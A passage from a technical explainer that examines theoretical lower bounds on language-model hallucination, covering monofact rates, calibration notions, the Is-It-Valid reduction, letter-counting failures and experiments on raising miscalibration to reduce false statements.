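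The study is too small and indirect to settle the matter. The correlation leaves out the nineteen invented papers, so it concerns only errors in the details of real ones. Niimi also compared all 100 references and found that those above the median of 818 citations scored higher for accuracy. But if the invented papers were counted as having no citations, they fell into the less-cited group and lowered its score by definition. The citation counts date from October 2025, more than a year after the model's training data end. GPT-4.1 was also post-trained, and the prompt required references with no explanation, which Niimi says effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know".

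Niimi's examples also show that a reference contains several facts. In one example, on a marketing topic, the model combined what looked like real authors' names, a real journal and a familiar kind of title into an article that does not exist. When the paper was real, the model tended to get the first author, year and title right and make up plausible details for the rest. A title may appear in hundreds of documents that omit the page numbers, so the monofact rate could be low for titles and higher for complete references. Anyone who applies the bound to references has to decide whether to count each title or each complete reference as a fact.

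### Estimating a monofact rate from real text

Outsiders cannot count the facts in undisclosed training data. Some corpora are open, but the monofact rate would be hard to measure even with the full text.

One obstacle is that developers put considerable effort into deduplication, the removal of repeated documents before training. In the earlier example of ten documents, the monofact rate was 40% and two famous people's birthdays appeared three times each. If the three documents about each famous person were copies of one article, deduplication would leave six documents with six different birthdays. The monofact rate would rise to 100%, but the next document from the original source would be just as likely as before to give a new birthday.

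The estimate fails here because it assumes independent draws from a single distribution, as Kalai and colleagues state in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. A deduplicated collection does not meet that assumption. Deduplication also makes it unclear whether a calibrated model should match the original source or the deduplicated one. The choice may affect hallucination, since Miao and Kearns question whether developers should deduplicate everything.

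Paraphrase makes counting harder still, because two wordings of one fact should count as two mentions of it. A program that looks for identical sentences would treat "born on 4 July 1951" and "her date of birth is 4/7/51" as two facts and overstate the monofact rate. A program that looks for a name and a date on the same page would count false mentions and understate the rate when two people share a name or the date refers to something else.

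Documents with several facts cause a different problem. If 100 obituaries each contain five facts found nowhere else, the formula gives 500/100, or 5, which cannot be a probability. *Innovation* follows Kalai and Vempala in setting aside the difference between documents and facts, which hardly matters for the theory because the mathematics depends only on the facts and their probabilities. But the difference matters to anyone counting facts in real documents. Dividing by the total number of fact mentions would keep the result from exceeding 1, but five facts from one obituary are not independent draws.

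The choice of denominator can mislead a reader. In the ten-document example, four of the six different birthdays appear once, which is 67% of the distinct facts. The monofact rate divides those four by the ten documents instead, which gives 40%. The common illustration that "20% of birthday facts appear exactly once" could be using either denominator.

Experiments on the bound have avoided these problems by choosing the monofact rate instead of measuring it. Miao and Kearns built training sets with the rates they wanted, as did Uzunoglu and colleagues. This is a sound way to test how the rate affects a model, but it does not measure the rate in any real pretraining corpus. Niimi's citation counts are only a rough substitute for such a measurement. The 20% figure for birthdays and the one-half figure for meals are illustrations, so no measurement supports a claim that a real model must exceed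 either of them.

### Error rates on benchmarks

If a benchmark uses questions chosen for difficulty, a model's score on it is not comparable to the minimum hallucination rate. The score is then not evidence of that minimum, even when a writer has no monofact rate to cite.

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 randomly chosen birthdays wrong, an error rate of 20%. Someone who wants a hard test keeps those 200 questions and only 50 of the 800 that the model got right. The error rate on the new test is 80%, but neither the model nor its training data has changed. A test of famous people's birthdays would lower the error rate instead, and that low rate would not refute the bound.

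Even without deliberate selection, a benchmark usually counts each question once, whereas the bound weights questions by how often they occur in the training distribution. Einstein's birthday therefore counts for far more in the bound than a stranger's.

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the politician Santa Anna was vice president. Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. They use this result to argue that accuracy scores reward guessing, and do not present it as a test of the bound. A test would need the singleton rate for questions of this type, and questions drawn in the same proportions as in the training data. It would also need a base model, and o4-mini has gone through post-training.

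## Checking whether the error is a failure of reasoning

A wrong sum and an invented birthday are both plausible false statements, but the 2023 bound covers only the birthday. The 2025 extension by Kalai and colleagues covers both, but for sums the minimum error rate depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that separates them better can have a lower minimum or none.

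### Rules settle cases that the data omit

The 2023 proof assumes that each unseen statement is very unlikely to be true, given the training data. Arithmetic breaks this assumption because a rule learned from other examples can make a sum certain to be true even if no document contains it. A model can therefore put a lot of probability on unseen sums without stating a false one.

Deduction works the same way. Suppose the training documents contain the statements that Ana is older than Ben and that Ben is older than Carla. It follows that Ana is older than Carla, even if no document compares the two. The training data matter even less in letter counting, because the word is in the question. Kalai and Vempala likewise see no clear statistical reason why summaries must contradict their source text, since a developer who can check summaries against the source can discard those that contradict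 it.

Even when the data determine a rule, a particular model may fail to learn it and then make errors that the 2023 theorem does not explain. Kalai and Vempala note that people often class such mistakes as reasoning or arithmetic errors rather than hallucinations. A study that counts wrong sums as hallucinations measures something broader than the rate in the theorem, so a high rate in that study is not evidence for the theorem.

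### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues connect writing an answer with judging one in order to cover errors of every kind. In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier sees a prompt with a candidate response and labels the response valid or erroneous. Half of the test examples are valid responses from the training distribution, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are errors, chosen uniformly at random from the plausible wrong responses to the prompt. For example, "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is valid, and "There are 3 Ls in SPELL" is an error.

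Any language model can serve as a classifier, so nobody has to train a separate one. The classifier labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold, and erroneous otherwise. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible erroneous responses, or by the smallest such number if it differs between prompts. For a question with 10,000 possible answers, one of them correct, the threshold is 1/9,999, or about 0.01%.

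This classifier can fail by rejecting a valid response to which the model gave too little probability, or by accepting an error to which the model gave too much. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples on which either happens. Flipping a coin would give a rate of 1/2.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the 2025 preprint states that for any language model and any error-free training distribution,

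error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (most valid responses to any prompt)/(fewest erroneous responses to any prompt) − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model's response to a prompt is wrong. The ratio in the middle is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. The last term, δ, is the calibration gap, the difference between the share of the model's responses that lie above the threshold and the share of training responses that do. Unlike the 2023 bound, this inequality has no failure probability, because the model and the distribution are both fixed.

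The proof treats the responses above and below the threshold separately. The threshold is 1/K, where K is the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.

1. Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are errors that it accepts. For a given prompt, the model generates each of these with a probability of more than 1/K. The same error makes up at most 1/(2K) of the test examples for that prompt, since errors fill only half of the test and there are at least K of them. The model's error rate above the threshold is therefore at least twice the misclassification rate there.
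2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid responses that it rejects. Valid responses fill the other half of the test, so doubling the share of these mistakes gives the total probability that the training distribution places below the threshold. The model places nearly the same total there, with a difference of at most δ. Only a little of the model's total can belong to valid responses, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The rest consists of errors.

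Adding the two parts gives the theorem. The factor of 2 comes from the even split of the test examples, and it makes the result strong when a model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For birthdays that never appeared in training, the classifier can do no better on average than a coin flip. Doubling this misclassification rate of 1/2 gives a minimum error rate near 1 for those birthdays. This is how the theorem recovers the bound for arbitrary facts.

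For arithmetic, the misclassification rate can be anywhere between zero and one half. Suppose each question has 10,000 possible answers, only one of them correct. On 20% of the questions, a model gives the correct answer too little probability to pass the threshold, and it rarely gives a wrong answer enough probability to pass it. The misclassification rate is then about 10%. If δ is 0.01, the minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.0001 − 0.01, or about 19%. If a better model gives the correct answer too little probability on only 2% of the questions, the minimum falls to about 1%.

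A low misclassification rate does not imply a low error rate, so the theorem doesn't work in reverse. Suppose that on every question a model gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and one particular wrong answer 40%. The classifier wrongly accepts that answer but rejects the other 9,998 wrong answers, so its misclassification rate is about 0.005%. The calibration gap and the theorem's lower bound on the error rate are both zero, yet the model is wrong 40% of the time. The misclassification rate is low because the classifier is tested on randomly chosen errors, which are easier to reject than the high-probability errors the model tends to generate.

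### A minimum that depends on the model family

A reader rarely knows the misclassification rate of a particular model, but a whole family of models may share a limit. A family could be every model that has a given design, whatever values training gives its parameters. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model in the family can reach, at any threshold. No member can do better than opt, so it can replace the misclassification rate in the theorem:

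error rate ≥ 2 × opt − (most valid responses to any prompt)/(fewest erroneous responses to any prompt) − δ.

If opt is large, no amount of training data will help, and the developer has to change the design or accept miscalibration. If opt is zero, some member of the family could classify every response correctly, so a model that still makes errors is a poor fit, and better training might be enough to fix it. Kalai and colleagues call both cases "poor models", but only a large opt gives a minimum error rate that holds for the whole family.

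A stronger version applies to multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) × opt. This bound has no calibration term, so it holds even for badly calibrated models.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two words before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". The two sentences are equally common, and the choices are "her mind" and "his mind". The model's prediction depends only on the words "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability in both cases. If that probability is 70%, the model is wrong 30% of the time after "She" and 70% of the time after "He", an average of one half. Any other probability gives the same average.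 The formula also gives one half, since C is 2 and opt is 1/2.

No fact is missing here, and more training sentences would not help a trigram model. A model that used the previous eight words would have the pronoun in its input and could get both sentences right. Extending the trigram method that far is impractical because the data required grows exponentially with the number of words used. Later designs handle long contexts in other ways, so the minimum of one half was a limit of trigram models, not of language models in general.

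Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) see a more permanent limit. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists reasoning among five areas where theoretical barriers restrict what scaling can achieve. They argue that training a model to predict likely text rewards familiar patterns over valid inference. This may well explain why a model trained only in that way reasons badly on unfamiliar problems. But neither their argument nor the poor-model bound establishes a minimum error rate that would remain if the training changed.

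The same paper also cites a 35-percentage-point rise in accuracy from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on GSM-8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A minimum error rate caused by missing facts would not fall like this unless those facts entered the training data.

### Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK

The 2025 preprint uses letter counting as its main example of a poor model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to give a number only if it knew. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3 every time. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

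The contrast suggests that V3 did not fail for lack of information. If the two models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, R1 is the better model for this task. They suggest that V3's difficulty comes partly from tokens, the chunks into which a language model divides text. V3 receives DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as eight separate letters, and writing the letters out one at a time gets around this.

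Tokens make counting letters harder but not impossible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that the number of times a letter occurs in a word is the sum of its occurrences in the word's tokens. For D in DEEPSEEK, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0. A model could in principle store the letter counts of every token in its vocabulary and add them up. Tokens alone therefore don't force opt to be large, and V3's mistake may come more from poor fit than from a limit on its whole model family.

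Experiments also suggest that tokens are only part of the cause. *See the Text* (2025) tested an unchanged model with 3 billion parameters on counting letters in 5,000 strings, first from ordinary tokens and then from images of the text. Accuracy rose from 57.99% to 63.83%, so the switch removed about a seventh of the errors. Reading from images may cause errors of its own, so this result could understate the role of tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested models on counting the items in a list. Every model was 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate on random strings than on the comparison items, although each string took about four times as many tokens. The random strings were also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

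A single correct count is weak evidence that a model can count. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families scored close to 33% on letter counting, which is what random answers would score. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same number, typically 1, whatever the word. A model that answers 1 whatever the word would get the DEEPSEEK question right. R1's written steps are better evidence than its final answer, because they show it checking each letter.

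Longer reasoning can also go wrong. *SubTokenTest* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that depend on individual characters, distinguishes errors due to tokens from "overthinking", in which a reasoning model writes long, circular explanations of a simple problem. R1's success therefore does not show that more reasoning will correct every error of this type.

### Questions that are too hard to compute

Some questions have a definite answer that no practical computer could find. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two people who share a secret key. Each training example pairs an encrypted message with its correct decryption, and the model must answer "What is the decryption of h?" for an encrypted message h. The training examples may contain enough information to determine the key, but if the encryption is secure, no efficient method can extract it.

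The Is-It-Valid problem makes this precise. Without the key, a classifier cannot separate true pairs of messages and encryptions from false ones much better than by flipping a coin. Let β measure how far it beats chance, so that β is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect classifier. If the classifier built from the model misclassifies more than (1 − β)/2 of the examples, the model gives wrong decryptions with probability at least

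1 − β − 2/(number of possible messages − 1) − δ.

With a million possible messages and both β and δ equal to 0.01, the minimum error rate is about 98%. A larger model would not lower it without breaking the encryption or obtaining the key. The minimum for hard computation therefore differs from the one for letter counting, which a better model can remove.

Even so, a hard problem doesn't force a model to state something false, although it limits how often a calibrated model can be right. "I don't know" counts as a valid response in this example, so a model that always gave it would make no errors. Its calibration gap would be 1, the largest possible, because the training examples always contain the decryption and never an abstention. The inequality would then set no minimum error rate.

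The example is deliberately artificial, since few people ask a chatbot to break a cipher. It also depends on the assumption that the encryption is secure. Someone who cites computational hardness to explain an ordinary mistake needs to show that the problem is computationally hard. Multiplying two long numbers and counting letters are both computationally easy.

### Sorting an observed error by cause

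Kalai and colleagues name five causes of error that matter here: missing knowledge, a poor model, hard computation, false training data and unfamiliar prompts. Several may contribute to one mistake. The steps below can help find the main one if the reader asks the model each question several times, since its answers may vary.

1. Reword the question in a more ordinary way that keeps the same answer. If the errors stop, the cause is probably an unfamiliar prompt. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in the training data and mislead some models.
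2. Decide where the answer has to come from. If a person could work it out from the question and general rules, go to step 4. If the person would have to look it up, continue with step 3.
3. Search public sources for both the correct answer and the model's answer. If the model's answer is a common mistake, suspect false training data. If the correct answer is common, the model has probably stored it badly, which makes it a poor model for that fact. If the correct answer is rare or absent, suspect missing knowledge.
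4. Find out whether any known method could produce the answer in a reasonable time. If not, the cause is hard computation. If so, the remaining explanation is a poor model, and a stronger model that answers correctly would support it.

The diagnosis determines which theorem, if any, is relevant:

| Main cause | Proven minimum error rate | What could remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Yes, for calibrated models, if the facts are arbitrary | Supplying the fact, or abstaining |
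| Poor model | Only for models that share the limitation | A better model |
| Hard computation | Yes, for calibrated models | Abstaining |
| False training data | Not from Theorem 1, which assumes error-free data | Correcting the data, or post-training |
| Unfamiliar prompt | Not from Theorem 1, which assumes that training and use have the same mix of prompts | Training on similar prompts |

Mohsin and colleagues give a separate minimum for errors caused by false training data. They state that as the amount of data grows, the expected hallucination rate cannot fall below the share of training examples that are false, which they put at 2–3% for common collections of web text. Kalai and colleagues do not treat this cause formally, but they point out that post-training reduces some of the resulting errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A minimum for a model that imitates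 its data therefore does not necessarily hold for the chatbot after post-training.

The steps can leave more than one possible cause. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, an abbreviation used by the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". The right answer cannot be worked out from the four letters, so the cause is neither a failure of reasoning nor a hard computation. The three answers also have nothing in common, which makes a widespread false source unlikely. But an outsider cannot tell whether the guild's name was missing from the training data or the models saw it and stored it badly. The mistake would be an example of the 2023 bound only if the name was missing.

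## Checking which kind of calibration is meant

Researchers use "calibrated" for at least four properties of a language model. The bounds use only two, generative calibration in the 2023 paper and the calibration gap, δ, in the 2025 paper. Evidence that a model has one of the others does not show that it must hallucinate.

### Four properties with one name

| Property | What it compares | Role in the bounds |
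|---|---|---|
| Generative calibration | The model's probability of stating a factoid, and the average probability of such factoids in the training distribution | The 2023 bound subtracts any miscalibration |
| Calibration gap (δ) | The shares of the model's responses and of training responses that lie above one probability threshold | The 2025 bound subtracts it |
| Token or multiple-choice calibration | The probability of the next token, or of an option such as "B", and how often that token or option is right | None |
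| Confidence calibration | The confidence attached to an answer, and how often such answers are correct | None |

Generative calibration concerns pieces of information rather than words. Kalai and Vempala chose it because any fact can be written in many ways, so the probabilities of single tokens reveal little about the facts a model states. They give the example of trigram models, which are naturally calibrated at the token level but mostly write gibberish, so hallucination was never a major problem for them. The drawback is that measuring generative calibration requires adding up the probabilities of every wording of each fact.

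The calibration score also depends on how the factoids are grouped. An exact copy of the training distribution usually scores poorly if all the factoids form a single group, but perfectly if each probability level has its own group. The 2023 bound holds for any number of groups, but a miscalibration of 0.05 means little unless the reader knows the grouping.

The calibration gap is a much weaker measure because it checks only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with no knowledge of language can have a δ of zero by giving every plausible response the same probability. But δ is easy to estimate. An auditor draws responses from the model and from the training distribution, and counts how many in each set lie above the threshold. The second set has to be text that the model did not see in training. A model that has memorised its training documents gives them all a high probability,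 so an auditor who reused them would miss a large gap.

Both papers reprint a pair of graphs about multiple-choice calibration from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The graphs compare the probability that GPT-4 gave to an answer on a multiple-choice test with how often that answer was right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. The graphs are a useful historical example of how post-training can change a model, but they can't give a value for either bound, because the only possible responses were A, B, C and D, while the bounds concern a very large set of possible statements. Kalai and Vempala note under the graphs that this is not the calibration they study.

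When most people call a chatbot well calibrated, they mean confidence calibration. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, connects this with a model's awareness of the limits of its knowledge. That awareness is valuable, but neither proof uses it.

### Accurate confidence in a miscalibrated model

The proofs use calibration only to show that a model places a lot of probability on statements it cannot check. Generative calibration does this because it ties the model's output to the training distribution, where unseen facts make up a known share. Confidence calibration ties a model's confidence to the truth of its answers, but it doesn't constrain how often the model makes any particular kind of statement.

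A model can have confidence calibration without generative calibration. Suppose a model only repeats facts from its training documents, which contain no errors, and adds that it is 100% confident in each one. All of its statements are true, so its confidence is exactly right. But if facts missing from those documents make up 20% of the training distribution, the model never produces them, and its generative calibration is poor.

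A model can also have good generative calibration but poorly calibrated stated confidence. Kalai and Vempala's algorithm from the earlier section repeats memorised facts 80% of the time and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random. Its generative calibration is almost perfect, but if it attached 100% confidence to every statement, about a fifth of those statements would be false.

A model may be able to identify its own false statements. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies that detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its probabilities or its answers to further questions. They see no conflict between these results and their theorem, because they would expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its objective were to predict text. Such a model might classify a sentence about a stranger's lunch as almost certainly invented and still generate it, because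 similar sentences are common in the training distribution.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Miao and Kearns use the 2023 definition in their formulas, but in words they describe confidence calibration, where among statements a model rates near some probability, the same proportion are factual. The difference is large for a model that copies the training distribution exactly. Everything it generates is true, but it may generate each statement with a probability of only one in a million. This model is perfectly calibrated under the definition in the formulas, but would be extremely underconfident under the one given in words.

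In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues invite the same confusion when they write that "aligned models should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated" ("aligned" here means after post-training). The sentence is in a paragraph about δ, so "calibrated" means agreeing with the training distribution. The claim follows from the bound. For example, if birthdays have a singleton rate of 0.20 and there are 100 million training examples, the bound for arbitrary facts subtracts about 0.005 for lucky guesses and 0.015 for sampling error. With 99% confidence, a model that never gets a birthday wrong must therefore have a δ of at least 0.18.

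The same paper recommends tests that specify how sure a model should be before it answers. A model needs accurate confidence to do well on them, so the sentence is not advice to make models misjudge their own reliability. The sentence also applies only to some subjects. If a model can separate all right answers from wrong ones, as it might for spelling, the bound sets no minimum error rate and the model can be both truthful and calibrated.

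### Why pretraining makes δ small

Pretraining adjusts a model to minimise cross-entropy, the log-loss mentioned earlier. This loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to a text from the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues show with a short calculation that a model at a minimum of this loss has a δ of zero, provided it can make one simple adjustment.

Let T be the share of the training distribution that lies above the threshold and M the share of the model's output that does, so that δ is the size of the difference between T and M. Multiply every model probability above the threshold by a factor s, then divide all of the model's probabilities by 1 − M + sM so that they still add up to 1. The loss becomes

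loss(s) = loss(1) − T ln s + ln(1 − M + sM).

The slope of this curve at s = 1 is M − T, and its absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, moving s slightly in one direction lowers the loss. So if training has brought a model to a minimum, and the model is flexible enough to imitate this rescaling, δ is zero.

For example, suppose 70% of the training distribution lies above the threshold but only 60% of the model's output does. The slope is −0.10, so raising s reduces the loss. The best value of s is about 1.56, which brings the model's share up to 70% but lowers the loss by only about 0.03 bits per response. A model whose loss is close to the minimum could therefore still have a gap of this size, so the argument gives a reason to expect a small δ but does not guarantee that δ is zero.

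The calculation averages the loss over the whole training distribution, not over the training documents alone. The model with the lowest possible loss on those documents reproduces them in exactly the proportions in which they occur. It gives every other document zero probability, so its loss on new text is infinite. The argument therefore applies only to models that predict new text about as well as they predict their training text.

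Full generative calibration requires more than a small δ. A model would have to match the training distribution at every probability level, so it would need the flexibility to rescale each level separately. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which minimising log-loss makes neural networks calibrated, but they acknowledge that it concerns a different architecture and a different notion of calibration. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues cite studies showing that pretrained models satisfy "related forms of calibration". The case that large base models are generatively calibrated therefore rests on theory and on measurements of related properties.

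### Why post-training need not preserve it

The slope of the loss matters only while developers are minimising that loss. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a reward, such as high ratings from people or correct answers, and the calculation does not rule out a large δ where that reward is highest. A model that earns more reward by never mentioning strangers' birthdays will stop mentioning them, however often they occur in the pretraining text.

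Some post-training still uses cross-entropy, for example when developers fit a model to sample conversations. The same calculation then applies, with the sample conversations as the training distribution. The model moves towards calibration with those conversations, which may contain far fewer obscure facts than the original text. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated in the sense of the bounds therefore has to name the distribution.

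Post-training can worsen or improve confidence calibration. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* describes it as often good after initial training and frequently compromised afterwards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training for confidence calibration improved it, and that models with as few as 4 billion parameters matched frontier models of the time on this measure. Across several frontier models, higher accuracy did not go with better confidence calibration. These findings are encouraging for users who rely on a chatbot's confidence, but they do not show whether its statements still follow the distribution of the pretraining text, so they do not establish whether the condition in the bounds holds.

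### Miscalibration does not guarantee truthfulness

When the missing mass is large, a model can avoid hallucinating only if it is miscalibrated. The model that repeats its training facts gives every unseen factoid a probability of zero, so these factoids form one group. That group's probability in the training distribution is the missing mass, so the model's miscalibration is at least the missing mass, which is 0.20 in the earlier worked example.

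But a model can also be miscalibrated and hallucinate as much as before. If the algorithm that picks an unseen factoid 20% of the time always picks the same one, such as a false date of birth for a particular stranger, its hallucination rate is still 20%. Its miscalibration rises from almost nothing to about 0.20, because it now gives one false statement the probability that the training distribution gives to all the unseen facts together. The 2023 bound then no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate for this model. A model that only repeated that date would be even more miscalibrated and would always be wrong.

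A fall in calibration after post-training is therefore no evidence that hallucination has fallen. Hallucination falls if post-training moves probability from unseen falsehoods to known facts, but not if it only moves probability from one falsehood to another.

### Innovation, with or without calibration

This suggests measuring directly how much probability a model places on unseen statements. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava call this the innovation rate, and say that a model innovates if the rate is above zero. They keep the 2023 setting and two of its assumptions, that facts are rare (at most F in the world) and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be a fact. They do not need regular probabilities or calibration.

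Hallucination always requires innovation in this setting, because everything in the training documents is true. Conversely, a model that innovates also hallucinates with high probability, at least 1 − F/U, where U is the number of unseen statements. This is because an innovating model gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, and any particular unseen statement has at most an F/U chance of being true. This is why the paper's title calls innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. Calibration is one cause of innovation, since a perfectly calibrated model must innovate whenever there is any missing mass.

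Their main bound on the rate is that, with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − F/(ηU)).

With one fact per million unseen statements and η = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so a model that devotes 17% of its output to unseen statements must hallucinate at least 16.998% of the time. The bound has no term for miscalibration, so it also applies to the model that kept repeating one false date of birth, for which the 2023 bound gives no useful lower limit. If unseen statements are only approximately equally likely to be true, with each at most r times as likely as average, F/(ηU) becomes rF/(ηU). The bound hardly changes for moderate values of r.

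Das and Srivastava's proof is largely the last step of the 2023 proof. They take the probability on unseen statements as given, so they do not need calibration to establish it.

The size of the training set doesn't appear in the formula either, so more text alone does not remove hallucination from a model that still innovates. More text may lower the innovation rate because it leaves fewer facts unseen. But it cannot make the remaining unseen statements more likely to be true on average, as long as the data don't indicate which ones are facts.

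Two other bounds in the paper are much weaker in practice. One holds with the higher probability of 1 − F/U but guarantees only the innovation rate divided by F + 1. In a world with a million facts, an innovation rate of 17% then yields a minimum hallucination rate of about 0.00002%. The other goes back to the missing mass:

hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(F + 1) − 1/(ηU) − miscalibration.

With a missing mass of 0.20 and miscalibration of 0.03, the right-hand side of the bound is negative for any world with more than five facts. The bound settles a theoretical point about large training sets but isn't useful for estimating a hallucination rate.

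The innovation rate is useful in practice because a developer who has the training data can estimate it by generating statements and checking which ones are new. Das and Srivastava tried this with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and compared the share of new statements with the share that judges rejected. People labelled about 900 statements for one set of judgments, and language models produced four more sets. The two shares stayed close in all five sets.

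This is weaker support than it sounds, because the judges decided whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. They would have rejected garbled sentences but accepted fluent, false ones. In a second experiment, on made-up records of people's lives, the innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal. Das and Srivastava admit that one might have expected this, since the records had no structure that a model could have used to produce a correct new one.

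Exact matching also counts a reworded training sentence as new, so they tried a second measure that ignores any statement a language model rates as at least 0.95 similar to a training sentence. This measure also followed the hallucination rate closely.

The result applies only when unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Arithmetic can break this assumption, because a model can write correct sums it has never seen and so innovate without hallucinating. People's feedback can also break it, by giving the developer information about unseen statements that the training documents did not. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback may reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

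### Raising miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns tested whether making a model less calibrated can lower its hallucination rate when the monofact rate stays the same. To set the monofact rate, they copied each fact a random number of times and drew the training set from the copies. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts get many copies and most get few. By changing the shape of this distribution, they could vary the training set from one in which most facts recur to one in which almost every fact appears once. Gaussian and Poisson distributions did not give them a wide enough range of monofact rates.

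To change miscalibration separately, they gave extra weight to a randomly chosen part of the training set. In the bigram models, which learn by counting how often one item follows another, they counted the chosen records one extra time. In one experiment, adding weight to 312 of 5,000 training records halved hallucination in some cases, with the strongest effect when the monofact rate was high. When they added the same weight to every record, miscalibration and hallucination returned to their original levels, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

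They then fine-tuned four small neural language models, two from Google's T5 family and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, on invented biographies. They generated 10,000 of these, each with seven attributes such as a birth date, a college and an employer, and wrote them up using four templates. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured hallucination as the share of false statements when a model wrote freely, and inaccuracy as its error rate when completing a prompt such as a name followed by "'s birthday is".

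The 40% reduction mentioned earlier comes from T5-Small with a monofact rate of 27.65%. For the last part of training, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while hallucination fell. Inaccuracy dipped slightly, then settled at roughly its previous level.

They conclude that the method does not compromise accuracy, which is true compared with when the repetition began. But in a model that continued training as normal, inaccuracy kept falling slowly while the hallucination rate stayed high. A developer who repeats examples therefore gives up some further improvement in recall to get fewer false statements.

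The effect also depended on the type of model and on when the repetition took place:

| Models | Repetition at the start of training | Repetition at the end | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no effect on hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no effect |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no effect |

The last column is hard to explain if miscalibration by itself reduces hallucination. The increase for the GPT-2 models also shows that a treatment that helps one kind of model can harm another. GPT-2 has the decoder-only design that most chatbots now use, so the 8–10% figure is probably more relevant to them. The paper's conclusion advises repeating examples at the end of training, which would have backfired on both GPT-2 models.

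Miao and Kearns think the method works by making a model overconfident about the repeated facts. The model then draws more of its statements from facts it has learned well and fewer from the range where it is uncertain, in which facts seen once are hard to tell from plausible falsehoods. This explanation fits the result about innovation, although they did not measure the innovation rate. They expect that repeating facts seen only once would work better than repeating a random selection, but they did not test this.

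They also offer a version of the bound for developers who don't know the training distribution. It replaces miscalibration with a quantity based on the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here, the divergence compares how often the training documents fall into each probability group with how often the model's own statements do.

As worded, this version cannot hold for every model. A model that repeats its training documents at random matches them perfectly, so the divergence is zero and the formula implies a hallucination rate close to the monofact rate, even though the model never hallucinates. The proof uses an inequality that requires the groups to be fixed in advance, but these groups come from a model trained on the same documents. Comparing the model with documents it was not trained on would avoid the problem. The experimental results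 do not depend on this version, because Miao and Kearns knew the true distribution and calculated miscalibration exactly.

The study appeared in February 2026 in a journal that lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech. The initials and affiliations match those of Kalai and Vempala, so the reviewers were well placed to check the use of their theorem but were not independent of it. The models were small, the biographies were synthetic, and the training was fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong, and they leave open whether heavy repetition would harm rule-based skills such as arithmetic and counting letters.

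## Checking whether the model may say it does not know

The 2023 version of the bound leaves out abstention, but the 2025 version covers models that may say "I don't know." The training text in that version also contains such responses, yet a calibrated base model still errs at about the singleton rate. If the model abstains only as often as these responses appear in the training text, it will guess the rest of the time. To avoid the errors, it has to abstain more often than that on the questions it cannot answer.

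### The theorem with abstention included

Kalai and colleagues prove this in their Arbitrary Facts model, the setting described earlier in which the correct answer to each question is chosen at random. Each question also has its own probability of being answered when it appears in the training text. Otherwise the response is "I don't know", which counts as valid. For example, if people on a forum answer 80% of birthday questions and say they don't know the other 20%, that probability is 0.8.

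A question counts toward the singleton rate if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, no matter how many times it also appears with the response "I don't know". The denominator, N, is the number of all training examples, including abstentions.

The result is Theorem 2 in the preprint and Theorem 3 in *Nature*. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

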